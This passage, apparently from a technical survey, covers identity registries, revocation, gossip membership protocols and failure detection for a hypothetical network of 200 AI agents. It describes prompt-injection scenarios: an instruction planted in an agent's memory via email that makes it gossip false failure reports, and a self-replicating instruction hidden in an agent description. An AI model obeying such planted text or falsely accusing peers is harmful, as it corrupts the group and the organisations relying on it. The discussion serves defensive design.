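3. The authority obtains an identity certificate for the agent's versioned name, such as ans://v1.0.0.agent201.manufacturer.example, from a private certificate authority. A separate server certificate for the domain comes from an ordinary public one, unless the operator already has one.
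4. The authority records the registration in a transparency log, a public record to which it can only add.
5. The operator installs the certificates and publishes DNS records that point to the agent and its log entry.

A peer chooses how much to check. At the "bronze" level, it checks only the server certificate. At "silver", it also compares the certificate with its fingerprint in signed DNS records, and at "gold", it checks the log as well. The levels describe what the peer checked, so two peers can reach different levels with the same agent.

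The operator can revoke a registration with a signed request, and the authority must revoke it if the domain passes to someone else. Outside monitors can report a mismatch between an agent's current records and the log, but the authority may not act on a single monitor's report and must confirm the mismatch itself. Once it has done so, it first suppresses the agent, which is reversible.

No single company has to run every ANS registration authority, but each agent depends on the one that registered it, and Courtney and colleagues still list a federation of authorities as future work. The DNS is also hierarchical. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, was therefore only partly accurate when it announced in June that ANS would work without "centralized control".

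The announcement also claimed that users could verify an agent's permissions and whether its code has changed. The draft supports a weaker claim, that its registration authority establishes who the agent is and the log shows which version the operator declared and when. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* likewise lets applications decide what a peer may do.

An "active" registration doesn't mean the agent is running. The monitors distinguish an unreachable record from a changed one, but the target for noticing a change in the DNS records is 24 hours, which is far too slow for detecting crashes. To judge conduct, the draft relies on outside services that would score each agent from audits, transactions and disputes.

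On 10 November 2026, the Linux Foundation launched ANS as one of its projects, with seven specification documents and the support of eleven organisations. The foundation called the specification "formalized", but the project's site describes the documents as drafts under active development. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, people from the domain registrar GoDaddy hold three of the five seats on the steering committee. The first election must be held within 12 months, and after that no company may hold half or more of the seats.

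Early use of ANS consists of integrations with other software. For example, AGNTCY, another of the foundation's projects, can verify ANS identities in its directory of agents. This shows that the systems can work together, but not how many agents rely on them. The draft's performance figures are targets, including 1,000 registrations per hour for a registration authority. Every software change requires a new registration, so an authority that met this target could serve 168,000 agents that each change once a week.

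### Catalogs, blockchains and other identifiers

DNS-AID, a separate proposal, also puts agents in the DNS. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) explains that DNS-AID includes an agent's capabilities in the agent's domain name and requires signed DNS records for finding the agent and authenticating its address. ANS spreads the information over several records and files that a client has to assemble. It's FOSS reports that ANS has since adopted DNS-AID's format for its main records.

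Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is mainly a way to search for agents and tools. An organisation lists its agents and tools in a file called ai-catalog.json on its own domain, and independent registries index these files. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes moving the search out of the language model, which would otherwise have to read every description. A search service can also take into account the publisher's identity and patterns of use. An entry can include a "trust manifest", which Google describes as the cryptographic layer for proving that an agent is authentic. The client then connects to the agent directly.

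A publisher removes an agent by deleting it from the catalog. A registry can drop the agent from its own index, but other registries may keep listing it. The specification was still a proposal in August 2026, at version 0.91. One sign of adoption is ANS Finder, a search tool that the Linux Foundation says passes ARD's conformance tests for registries.

ERC-8004 uses three registries on a blockchain. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to its description, the reputation registry holds ratings from clients, and the validation registry holds the results of checks by outside validators. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can add an agent. Only the token's owner controls the entry, which protects the agent from censorship but also means nobody else can delist a fraud. If a thief steals the owner's key and transfers the token to another wallet, no authority can return it.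 ERC-8004 is the only one of these designs whose use has been measured on a large scale, and most of the entries were placeholders.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar et al., 2025) describes the NANDA index, which comes from a project led by MIT researchers. The index holds only a small record for each agent, which points to a signed document called AgentFacts that lists the agent's addresses and capabilities. Companies and governments could run their own registries and link them to the index. AgentFacts has room for outside evaluations and availability figures, so it could show whether an agent is running and how it has behaved if a trustworthy party supplied the data. Revocation in under a second is a design goal backed by a prototype, and a peer that has stored an old copy won't see the change until it fetches a new one.

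Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) are a format rather than a registry. The World Wide Web Consortium made them a standard in 2022, and the social network Bluesky gives one to every account. How a DID works depends on its method. With did:web, the identifier depends on a domain name and whoever controls it. With did:key, the identifier is the public key in another form. Anyone can create a did:key identifier without permission, but nobody can cancel it, so if a thief copies the private key, the owner has to start again under a new identifier.

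| Design | Who can add an agent | Who can remove it | Does it show that the agent is running? | Does it cover conduct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANS | Whoever controls a domain, through a registration authority | The operator or the authority | No | Only through outside services |
| ARD | Each publisher, in its own catalog | The publisher, and each registry in its own index | No | Registries may use data on past use |
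| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the fee | The token's owner | No | Yes, through ratings and validators' results |
| NANDA | Operators, in the index or a linked registry | The operator or that registry | Possibly, through reported availability | Possibly, through outside evaluations |
| DIDs | Anyone | The holder, if the method allows it | No | No |

The 200 agents therefore still need heartbeats or SWIM, whichever design the partners choose. ANS or did:web would suit the partners best, since each organisation has a domain and wants to control its own agents. Because there are only three of them, they could also run their own issuers and exchange keys by hand.

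### Withdrawing trust without one authority

Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires. The group needs it when someone steals a key or when a member has to leave permanently. Without a central server to ask, each peer must learn of the revocation in some other way.

Short-lived credentials make it possible to withdraw trust without sending out revocation notices. The manufacturer gives agent 57 a credential that lasts one hour and renews it as long as all is well. To remove the agent, the manufacturer stops renewing the credential. This takes little work, since 200 agents with one-hour credentials need one renewal every 18 seconds on average. However, each agent now depends on its issuer every hour, and if the manufacturer's issuer is down for longer than that, all the manufacturer's agents will be left without valid credentials.

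Alternatively, the issuer can sign a revocation and let the agents gossip it. Peers check the signature, so a liar can't forge one to expel somebody else's agent. A revoked key stays revoked, so the order in which messages arrive doesn't matter, which makes revocations easier to merge than news about who is alive.

An agent can also revoke its own key by signing the revocation with that key. This is safe even if the revocation comes from someone who has stolen the key, because a stolen key should be revoked anyway.

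The two methods work well together because peers have to store a revocation only until the credential would have expired anyway. With one-hour credentials, they can delete it after an hour plus an allowance for inaccurate clocks. Revocations don't need the long storage that deletion markers do, because an expelled agent that comes back after a weekend no longer has a valid credential.

### How long a stolen key remains useful

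Say a thief copies agent 57's private key at 12:00 and the manufacturer notices at 12:10. It immediately stops renewing the credential and signs a revocation. The thief could request renewals with the stolen key until then, so the worst case is a credential issued at 12:10 that lasts until 13:10. The total exposure is

exposure = time to notice the theft + time until the peer stops accepting the key

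Gossip reaches a connected peer in about seven seconds. Suppose another peer is cut off from the manufacturer and most of the group between 12:05 and 18:05, while the thief can still reach it.

| Peer | One-hour credential alone | Gossiped revocation alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected | 70 minutes | 10 minutes and 7 seconds | 10 minutes and 7 seconds |
| Cut off from 12:05 to 18:05 | 70 minutes | 6 hours and 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

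Gossip is much faster for connected peers, but only the credential's expiry limits the delay for a peer that is cut off. GoDaddy gives a lifetime of 90 days for the server certificates that ANS uses. A peer can check expiry without any connection, as long as its clock is reasonably accurate. Shortening the credential's lifetime to five minutes would cut the 70 minutes to 15, but honest agents would then lose their credentials after five minutes without contact with their issuer.

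How quickly the manufacturer notices the theft may matter more than any of this. If noticing takes a week, revoking in seven seconds rather than an hour makes little difference.

A peer that has heard of no revocation can't tell whether none exists or it has missed one. Each issuer could therefore send a short signed message every minute with the time and the number of revocations so far. A peer that has received no such message for five minutes knows its information is old. It can still forward routine tasks but refuse to pay anyone until the messages resume. In the example, the isolated peer would stop making payments at about 12:10, five minutes after its last message from the manufacturer.

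ANS aims for revocations to appear in its private certificate authority's lists within five minutes, but a peer may still miss one. If the transparency log is unreachable, Courtney and colleagues let the caller fall back on the server certificate and the signed DNS records, and record that it did so. This keeps agents working during an outage. However, an attacker can also force the fallback by blocking access to the log, so a peer should refuse the fallback for large payments.

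### What a transparency log adds

A dishonest or hacked issuer could secretly create a credential for an impostor. A transparency log is meant to expose this. The log computes a hash of each entry, a number that would almost certainly change if the entry did. It then hashes these numbers in pairs and repeats the process on the results until one number remains, called the root, which the operator signs. Altering any old entry would change the root.

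To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Similar proofs show that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one.

The manufacturer can search the log for its own domain and find an agent it never registered. The log doesn't block the false registration, so it helps only if somebody looks, and that might not happen for days.

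The operator could also keep two versions of the log, each with a correctly signed root. It could show the carrier a version in which agent 57 is active and the insurer one in which it is revoked, and neither could detect this alone. If the agents' gossip includes the latest root each has seen, they can compare roots, and two different roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. The ANS draft's design instead publishes the roots on a separate distributed ledger. The draft acknowledges that its other safeguards fail if the registration authority and the log's operator collude, and the same company may run both.

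An agent can also attach a receipt from the log to its description, so that a peer can verify the receipt without contacting the log. The receipt proves that somebody registered the agent at some point. It stays valid after a revocation, so peers still need a recent status.

### Remote attestation

A credential shows who operates an agent but not what program it runs. Remote attestation can supply some of that information. Some processors contain a private key certified by the chip's maker. When such a processor starts a protected program, it hashes the program's code. Agent 12 can then send a random number, which the processor signs together with the hash, and compare the hash with that of the program it expects.

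This proves that a genuine chip loaded this program. Agent 12 has to trust the chip's maker and whoever decided that the expected program was acceptable, and it has to trust that there is no known way to break into the chip. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, a specification for hardware-attested evidence about AI agents as they run, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others.

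Attestation doesn't show that the agent will behave well. An approved program may contain a mistake, and a hash of a language model's parameters doesn't show how the model will respond to an unusual request. Much of an agent's behaviour also depends on text it receives after the program starts. If instructions planted in a document take over the agent, the hash remains correct, because the program is still reading text and acting on it, as it was built to do.

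Attestation often doesn't even cover the model. An agent that rents its model from a provider can attest the small program on its own server, but the answers come from the provider's machines, which the provider would have to attest as well.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes linking the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity. It argues that registering an identity once is not enough because agents can replace their code. The paper uses a prototype to measure the overhead of checking the proofs, but leaves the full process of producing the evidence for later. ANS, too, lists hardware attestation as future work.

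### The same identity with a different agent behind it

Suppose the insurer tests agent 57 thoroughly on Monday and approves it for customs forms. On Tuesday, the provider replaces the agent's model. On Wednesday, an employee of the manufacturer edits the agent's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every task. On Thursday, the agent reads an email with a planted instruction and saves the instruction in its memory. By Friday, the agent may behave quite differently, yet it still has the same key, passes every challenge and holds a valid credential.

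| Change | Key and credential | ANS version number | Attestation of the agent's own program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider replaces the model | Still valid | Changes if the operator notices and registers a new version | Unchanged, since the model runs elsewhere |
| The operator edits the prompt | Still valid | Changes if the operator registers a new version | Changes only if the hash covers the prompt |
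| A planted instruction enters the memory | Still valid | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Courtney and colleagues say one of the problems that led them to ANS was that a model can be quietly replaced after a security audit. They therefore require a new version number and identity certificate for every change to the software. This works for honest operators, and a software kit reduces the work to one command. However, the monitors compare DNS records and published descriptions with the log, and neither shows which model is producing the answers. An operator can therefore replace the model without declaring the change and keep the old version number.

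If version 1.0.0 of an agent turns out to be easy to hijack, the operator can release 1.0.1, but peers may keep using 1.0.0. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes a grace period of 24 to 72 hours, after which the system automatically revokes the old version's certificate. The April draft sets no such deadline and leaves both versions active until the operator revokes one.

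The three organisations could also include the model's exact version, a hash of the prompt and the list of tools in each credential. A peer that sees a change could treat the agent as partly new, for example by checking its next 20 forms before relying on it again. Peers would still depend on the operator to report these details truthfully, unless attestation covers them.

Memory is harder to include because it changes with nearly every task, so peers would learn nothing from a new hash. They can detect a planted instruction only from the agent's behavior. Until they do, agent 57 can sign anything the attacker wants, including false reports that honest peers have failed.

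## Members that lie about other members

Suppose instructions planted in agent 57's memory make it work against the group. It still has a valid credential and answers every ping, but it gossips that monitor 7, which is working normally, has failed. In *Fireflies*, Johansen, Van Renesse and colleagues (2015) point out that SWIM lets any member declare any other failed, and that recipients remove the accused at once. Agent 57 can therefore use one message to remove the monitor that watches it. Some versions of SWIM let monitor 7 refute the declaration, but agent 57 can repeat it.

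### Four attacks on a membership list

SWIM is designed to handle crashes, lost messages and slow members, but not members that break its rules. The most direct way for a member to exploit this is to falsely accuse another member.

A hostile member can also keep a crashed accomplice on the list, for example so that the agents a dead monitor was assigned to watch stay unwatched. When someone asks three helpers to ping the accomplice, a hostile helper can falsely report a reply, and one such report clears the accomplice. If 20 of the 200 agents are hostile, about 27% of these checks include at least one hostile helper. This delays the accomplice's removal only briefly, since other members soon run checks with other helpers, and Johansen and colleagues accept that SWIM withstands this attack.

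Hostile members can refuse to pass on a refutation. Gossip normally reaches the group by other routes when a few members are silent, but a refutation has little time to do so before the suspicion timers run out. Withholding works much better in an eclipse attack, where everything the victim sends and receives passes through hostile members.

| Attack | What crash-only gossip assumes | What a valid signature leaves open |
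| --- | --- | --- |
| Accusing a healthy peer | Members report a failure only after a check has failed | The liar signs the lie with its own key |
| Keeping a crashed accomplice listed | Helpers forward only replies they have received | The helper signs its false claim |
| Withholding a refutation | Members pass on the news they receive | A missing message has no signature to check |
| Surrounding a victim | Most randomly chosen peers are honest | Every hostile peer has a genuine credential |

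Signatures are still necessary because, without them, agent 57 could raise another agent's incarnation number or forge a refutation in that agent's name. But a signature only proves who wrote a message, not that its contents are true.

Khan and colleagues warn that gossip quickly amplifies false statements, and they suggest that agents act on news only after several independent peers have sent it. But if agent 12 hears from five peers that monitor 7 has failed, all five may be repeating what agent 57 told them. Agent 12 therefore has to count only the signatures of members that checked monitor 7 themselves. Even then, 20 hostile agents can all sign the same false claim unless the protocol limits who may accuse whom.

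### How Fireflies restricts accusations

Fireflies gives every member a small set of observers that it did not choose, and honest members ignore accusations from anyone else. Applied to the 200 agents, it works as follows:

1. A certificate authority gives each agent a certificate with its public key, its address and a random identifier.
2. Each agent signs a note stating that it is alive. The note contains a counter like SWIM's incarnation number.
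3. The agents form several rings and each watches the next one in every ring, as in Rapid. To set the order of a ring, they hash every agent's identifier together with the ring's number and sort the agents by the result.
4. An observer pings the agent it watches. Each ping includes a challenge like the one at first contact, so no accomplice can answer for a crashed agent.
5. After several unanswered pings, the observer signs an accusation that refers to the agent's latest note, and gossips it. The number of pings depends on the measured message loss. At 10% loss, six pings keep the chance of a mistake below 1 in 10,000.
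6. Each recipient checks that the accuser is the nearest running observer in one of the accused agent's rings. If so, it starts a timer. Otherwise, it discards the accusation.
7. An accused agent that is still running signs a new note with a higher number, which cancels the accusation. If no new note arrives before the timer runs out, the recipient treats the agent as crashed.

A single accusation starts a timer that lasts twice as long as gossip should need to reach everyone. This leaves time for a rebuttal, and one rebuttal is enough to stop the timer. Rapid instead protects healthy members by requiring many alerts before removing anyone.

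The rings also determine which agents gossip with each other. Each agent connects to the next running agent in every ring and accepts connections only from the one before it. Hostile agents therefore can't choose to concentrate their connections on one victim.

### How many observers can be hostile

A hostile observer could repeatedly accuse the same agent, forcing it to keep sending rebuttals. Fireflies therefore lets each agent switch off some of its rings, which silences the observers on them. The number is limited because a hostile agent could otherwise silence all its honest observers and keep only its allies. With 2t + 1 rings, each agent may switch off at most t. If at most t of an agent's observers are hostile, this limit lets an honest agent silence all of them, while a hostile agent always keeps at least one honest observer.

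If a share p of the running members is hostile, the chance that a given agent has more than t hostile observers is

P = Σ C(2t + 1, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(2t + 1 − i), for i from t + 1 to 2t + 1

With seven rings and 10% of members hostile, the chance that all seven of an agent's observers are hostile is 1 in 10 million, but the chance that at least four are hostile is 0.27%. In a group of 200, this means a 42% chance that at least one agent has a hostile majority among its observers. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 15 rings, or 35 if 20% of members are hostile. The method fails altogether once half the members are hostile, which would happen if the manufacturer ran 120 of the 200 agents and turned against its partners.

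Johansen and colleagues configured Fireflies for 20% hostile members and simulated groups of up to 160 members that crashed and recovered every few hours. With 10% hostile members, the honest members' lists agreed once the crashes stopped. With 20%, some runs ended with conflicting lists because crashes among honest members had used up the safety margin.

In a two-day test on 376 machines around the world, a tenth of the members made accusations at every opportunity. Another tenth never accused anyone and did not forward accusations against crashed members. The hostile accusers mostly stopped after their victims switched off the relevant rings. Their accusations rose again when the researchers stopped a quarter of the machines and later restarted them, because each change gave some agents new observers. Gossip usually used less than 250 bytes per second per honest member.

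Fireflies' safeguards make it slower to remove a member. The tests used one gossip exchange every 30 seconds and a five-minute timer, which is ten rounds. With an exchange every second, ten rounds would take ten seconds, plus the time for the unanswered pings. Fireflies also doesn't handle network splits, and in one run two machines in China formed their own group.

The limit on rebuttals may cause trouble for AI agents. An honest member should rarely need more than t rebuttals in a short time, so Johansen and colleagues treat a higher number as grounds for withdrawing the member's certificate. An agent that stops answering pings whenever its model is slow would look like a member that provokes accusations on purpose, so here too a separate process should answer the pings.

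### What Fireflies needs from a certificate authority

Fireflies has no central list of running members, but it relies on the certificate authority for four things.

The authority must limit the hostile share of running members, which is harder than limiting the hostile share of all members. If 20 of the 200 agents are hostile and 100 honest agents go offline for the weekend, the hostile share of running agents rises from 10% to 20%, and 15 rings are no longer enough.

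It must also choose the identifiers at random. An agent that could pick its own would keep trying new ones until one placed it next to its victim in a ring. Deriving the identifier from the public key doesn't prevent this, because generating new keys takes little compute.

When an agent joins, the authority gives it either one trusted contact or at least t + 1 randomly chosen running members, because a newcomer whose first contacts were all hostile could end up in a fake group. The authority also revokes the certificates of members that provably break the rules.

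These duties are hard to carry out when three organisations each issue their own credentials. The insurer could try identifiers until one of its agents became an observer of a chosen victim. The organisations could prevent this by jointly generating each identifier at random. Each would publish the hash of a secret number, and once all three hashes were published, they would reveal the numbers and use the hash of all three as the identifier. Publishing the hashes first would stop any organisation from choosing its number to steer the result after seeing the others' numbers.

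### Keeping random samples random

With full lists, as in Fireflies, hostile entries can't push out honest ones. A partial view is easier to capture because a member has to drop an old entry to add a new one. *Brahms* (Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways to fill a view with hostile entries. Hostile members can flood a victim with their own addresses, or they can return only accomplices' addresses when asked for their list. If half of the entries in everyone's list are hostile, half of all requests go to hostile members and return only hostile entries. The other half return lists that are half hostile, so after one round 75% of the entries received are hostile.

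The Brahms protocol has each member keep two lists. The first, a working list for gossip, normally changes every round. In the simulated version, 45% of its entries come from peers that announced themselves, 45% from lists that the member requested and 10% from the second list. Each announcement must require some work from the sender, such as a small computation, so that nobody can flood the whole group at once. If a member receives more announcements than expected in a round, it leaves its working list unchanged.

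The second list holds random samples. Each slot has its own randomly chosen hash function. The member applies this function to every identifier it receives, and the slot keeps the identifier with the lowest result. An attacker gains nothing by repeating an identifier, because the function gives the same result each time. If the peer in a slot stops answering pings, the member empties the slot and starts again. Once a slot has processed the identifiers of all running members, each member is equally likely to occupy it.

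The table uses Bortnikov and colleagues' formulas for attackers who spread their announcements evenly. It assumes that the attackers' share of announcements equals their share of the membership.

| Hostile members | Hostile entries in the working list, without samples | The same, with 10% samples | Hostile entries in the sample list, eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 39% | 30% | 10% |
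| 20% | 64% | 52% | 20% |
| 30% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| 40% | 100% | 84% | 40% |

Without samples, the attackers fill the working lists completely once they send more than a third of the announcements. Samples ensure that some honest entries always remain, provided the honest members were connected at the start.

A newcomer is the easiest member to isolate because its sample list is still empty. With 1,000 members, 20% of them hostile, and 20 entries in each working list, a concentrated attack would isolate a newcomer that had no samples to draw on in about ten rounds. With 40 or more slots in each list, the newcomer almost certainly finds a permanent honest sample within a few rounds, before the attack can succeed. In simulations with up to 4,000 members, the complete protocol prevented isolation. Most of the analysis assumes 20% hostile members, so 20% is a safer planning figure than the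 one in the last row of the table.

Brahms still needs someone to stop one party from joining under many names. The 200 agents don't need Brahms, since each can hold the full list, but an open network of 100,000 agents would need it.

### Proof and suspicion in PeerReview

Fireflies and Brahms limit the damage that liars can do without identifying them. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that can prove to third parties that a member has broken the rules. Recall the insurer's monitor, which tells the carrier that agent 57 has failed and the manufacturer that it is fine. PeerReview would handle it like this:

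1. The monitor keeps a log of every message it sends or receives. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, which reveals later changes, as in a transparency log.
2. With each message, the monitor sends a signed hash of the matching log entry. The recipient logs the message too and returns a signed receipt. Each side can now prove that the other should have the message in its log.
3. Recipients forward the signed hashes to the monitor's witnesses, other members assigned to check it. The monitor can't show the carrier one log and the manufacturer another, because no single chain of hashes would match all its signatures.
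4. The witnesses regularly fetch the log. They start a copy of the approved program, feed it the recorded inputs and compare its output with what the monitor actually sent.
5. If the outputs differ, the log and the signed hash prove the misbehaviour. Any member can repeat the check without having to trust the witnesses.

If an event between the two messages, such as a missed heartbeat, explains the change, the replay produces the same two messages and clears the monitor.

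PeerReview permanently marks a member as "exposed" when there is proof against it. A member that fails to acknowledge a message or hand over its log is only "suspected", and the suspicion ends once it does so. Until then, other members can refuse to work with it, which gives it a reason to respond. Haeberlen and colleagues prove that the system never exposes an honest member and never suspects one forever.

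PeerReview only partly protects members against false accusations. If the monitor claims that agent 57 never answered a ping, agent 57 can produce the monitor's signed receipt for its answer. If the monitor refused to sign one, agent 57 can ask the witnesses to deliver the answer again, and the monitor must then acknowledge it or remain under suspicion. But the monitor can still claim that the answer arrived too late. PeerReview also can't detect whether a member reports outside facts truthfully. The paper's example is a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

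Each member must have at least one honest witness, unless it is honest itself. If a share f of n members is hostile and the group accepts a probability P that some member has only hostile witnesses, it needs

w = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)) / ln f

witnesses per member, rounded up. For 200 agents with 10% hostile and P = 1%, that is five. Certainty would take 20.

In a test of PeerReview with an email system, five witnesses per member raised average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. File servers with two witnesses each lost about two-thirds of their capacity, because every server also had to replay the work of two others. The servers could postpone this replay to quiet periods, but they then took longer to detect faults. PeerReview finds faults only after they have affected an honest member, so members still need to reach agreement before a large payment.

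### Replaying an agent whose output varies

PeerReview requires programs that always produce the same output from the same input. Haeberlen and colleagues handled ordinary exceptions by logging details such as the time of each event and the starting value of any random number generator. None of the systems they tested contained a language model.

A language model's output varies for two main reasons. The first is that the software usually picks each word partly at random, though a recorded starting value could reproduce those picks. The second, rounding, is harder to deal with. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.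 Operators who run their own model can fix the order of the arithmetic, but this usually slows the model down. An agent that rents its model has to rely on the provider to do this, and the provider may have replaced the model before a witness replays the computation.

Even rare differences in a replay would break PeerReview's central guarantee. If an honest agent takes 500 steps per day and 99% of them replay identically, witnesses would find about five mismatches a day, and the chance of exposing the agent on its first day would be over 99%.

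| What the witnesses do | What they can prove | What they miss or need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the model's answers as recorded inputs and replay only the surrounding program | That the program skipped a required check or sent conflicting messages | Answers that the operator invented |
| The same, with answers that the provider has signed | Also that the operator invented or altered an answer | They have to trust the provider |
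| Run the same model again with fixed arithmetic | Any departure from the approved model and program | Access to the model, and the cost of producing every answer again |
| Run a model again and compare the meaning of the answers | Nothing, since a difference justifies only suspicion | Small, deliberate changes |

As with attestation, none of these methods detects a planted instruction, because a perfect replay processes the same malicious email and produces the same actions. Haeberlen and colleagues note more generally that their system enforces a program's specification, even if the program's designers intended something else.

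Replay suits the small separate process that handles pings, accusations and membership lists, because that process contains no model and can log its timers and random choices. Limiting PeerReview to this process also protects privacy. Witnesses see everything in the logs they check, and the insurer is unlikely to let the carrier's agents read its prompts and customer files. The group could then prove many violations of the membership protocol, but would still need other evidence about the agents' work.

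### Text that a language model reads

Most membership protocols carry numbers and short codes, which ordinary programs process. Agents may also pass on free text, such as descriptions of their skills or explanations of their status. When an agent chooses a partner, its model may read this text, and models can't reliably tell a description from an instruction.

Suppose agent 57's description includes a sentence telling other agents to send agent 57 all customs forms and to repeat the sentence in their own descriptions. Gossip delivers the text to all 200 agents within seconds. If agent 12 follows the instructions, it publishes the sentence under its own valid signature, and removing agent 57 no longer stops the attack. Members that delete the text may also receive it again when they compare lists with others.

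The remedies proposed for false gossip don't fit this case well. Habiba and Khan want agents to accept only information that passes integrity checks or that several peers confirm. The hostile sentence has a valid signature, and once several agents have copied it, several peers appear to confirm it. Confirmation also comes too late if the model has to read the text to judge it.

A more dependable defence is to keep the model out of the membership protocol. Each message then has a fixed set of fields:

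- the agent's identifier, as a number
- its state, as one of a few agreed codes
- its incarnation number
- the time the message expires
- the sender's signature

An ordinary program checks the fields, rejects messages with anything extra and updates the list. The messages never reach the model. If the model needs a partner for a customs form, it requests one from the program, which returns the number of a suitable running agent. Skills can be codes from a list that the three organisations agree on. An attacker can hide an instruction in a long agent name, so the program should replace each name with a number or short label before showing it to the model.

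Some tasks require a free-text description. An agent can fetch it directly from the peer it describes and give it to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a code from the agreed list. A hostile description may still get agent 57 a task it shouldn't have, but it can't make that model send messages or pass the text on.

This separation is incompatible with the more ambitious plans for gossip among agents. GEACL, for example, is meant to merge agents' intentions and descriptions of capabilities based on what they mean. If language models do the merging, they have to read what other agents wrote.

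Fixed fields also don't ensure that a statement is true. Khan and colleagues mention agents that exaggerate their workload to avoid being given tasks. An agent can send the valid code "busy" when it isn't, and a peer can find out only by looking at the work it delivers.

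## Agents that respond but do poor work

Pings, credentials and signed membership messages don't show whether an agent fills in its customs forms correctly.

### Failures that only some observers notice

The term "gray failure" comes from cloud computing. In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues drew on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and attributed most cloud incidents to such failures. They define a gray failure as one where at least one program that uses a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own detector finds it healthy. Agent 57 would have a gray failure if the carrier kept receiving bad forms from it while every membership list showed it as running.

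In one type of incident, virtual machines lost their network connections, for example because of a faulty driver. A program on the same physical computer still collected their heartbeats locally and forwarded them, so the detector missed the failure and no repair began until a customer complained. Similarly, if a small separate process sends an AI agent's heartbeats, they can continue after the agent itself has stopped working properly. A progress counter doesn't detect poor work either, because it rises as much when the agent fills in a form wrongly as when it fills it in correctly.

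A few degraded agents can affect a lot of work. If 10 of the 200 agents are degraded and each shipment passes through 10 agents chosen at random, about 40% of shipments will involve at least one degraded agent.

Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several aspects of health and combining what many users of a component observe. A follow-up by Huang, Guo and colleagues, *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (2018), describes Panorama, a detector built around what a failing component's clients see. Existing detectors caught only one of the paper's test failures within 300 seconds. Cloud operators still have this problem. According to *Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* (2025), current methods rely on one kind of signal from each machine, and the usual response, such as a reboot, often isn't enough.

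### How a language-model agent gets worse

The model behind an agent can change without its operator doing anything. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three bugs intermittently lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model, and follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Two agents using the same model could therefore perform quite differently for a while.

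The software around the model can also corrupt an agent's context, the text that the model works from. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long delays.
- An update was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept working but forgot why it had made its earlier choices.
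- A new instruction told the model to keep its answers short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Users began to complain in early March, but Anthropic found it hard to tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, and human and automated code reviews had missed the bug.

Stale memory and broken tools can do similar harm. Agent 57 may have saved last year's customs codes, or its lookup tool may start returning empty results without an error message, leaving the model to guess. Quality can also decline without any single fault. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns work to other agents and, over hundreds of interactions, comes to favour some of them too much. It proposes an index that combines 12 measures of behaviour. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026)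 says that in industry, external measurements commonly stay normal while the work gets worse, and people notice only after many defects have built up.

Even several mistakes are weak evidence that an agent has degraded. Suppose a healthy agent gets 5% of its forms wrong and a degraded one 20%. A rule that flags any agent with two or more errors in eight forms would catch a degraded agent only half the time. It would also flag about 6% of healthy agents, or roughly ten of the 180 that do the group's ordinary work. The group must therefore stop bad forms now and, separately, collect enough evidence to decide whether to keep using the agent.

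### Reviewing work before anyone uses it

*MeshHeal* describes a system that does both without a central coordinator. Each agent consists of a language model and a controller, an ordinary program that handles its routing and records. When agent 57 finishes a form, the review works as follows:

1. Its controller picks a reviewer, which must be a directly connected peer in good standing with the skill that the form requires.
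2. The reviewer's model scores the form three times, independently, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any score of 0.40 or less, it must quote a concrete error. The median of the three scores counts.
3. The controller calls in two reviewers if the median is 0.40 or less, if the three scores differ widely, or if agent 57 is already under suspicion.
4. The two reviewers score the form separately, read each other's explanations and score it again. The average of their second scores is final.
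5. If the final score is 0.40 or less, both reviewers write a corrected version and one reviewer merges the two. The group uses the correction, but the low score stays on agent 57's record.

In one test, a degraded agent fluently described a shape with three corners as a hexagon. One reviewer scored the description 0 and the other scored it 0.5. After reading each other's explanations, both scored it 0, and the answer was corrected to "triangle".

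Discussion doesn't always help, because it can spread one agent's error to the others as well as pool evidence. *POIROT* (2026), a method by which agents jointly work out where a failure occurred, therefore lets researchers switch off each level of interaction. In MeshHeal's tests, the second stage reduced false alarms from 5.3% to 4.4% of healthy agents' outputs, but it also flagged slightly fewer of the degraded agents' outputs, 88% instead of 90%.

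The rule for differing scores rarely applies. It requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55, and the standard deviation of three scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.58. Scores of 0, 1 and 1 qualify, but 0, 0.5 and 1 do not. So in practice, a second opinion depends almost entirely on the first reviewer giving a low score.

### Deciding that an agent has declined

The review scores also show whether an agent is getting worse over time. MeshHeal compares each score with those of peers in good standing that recently did the same type of task with the same skill:

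shortfall = peers' average recent score − the agent's score

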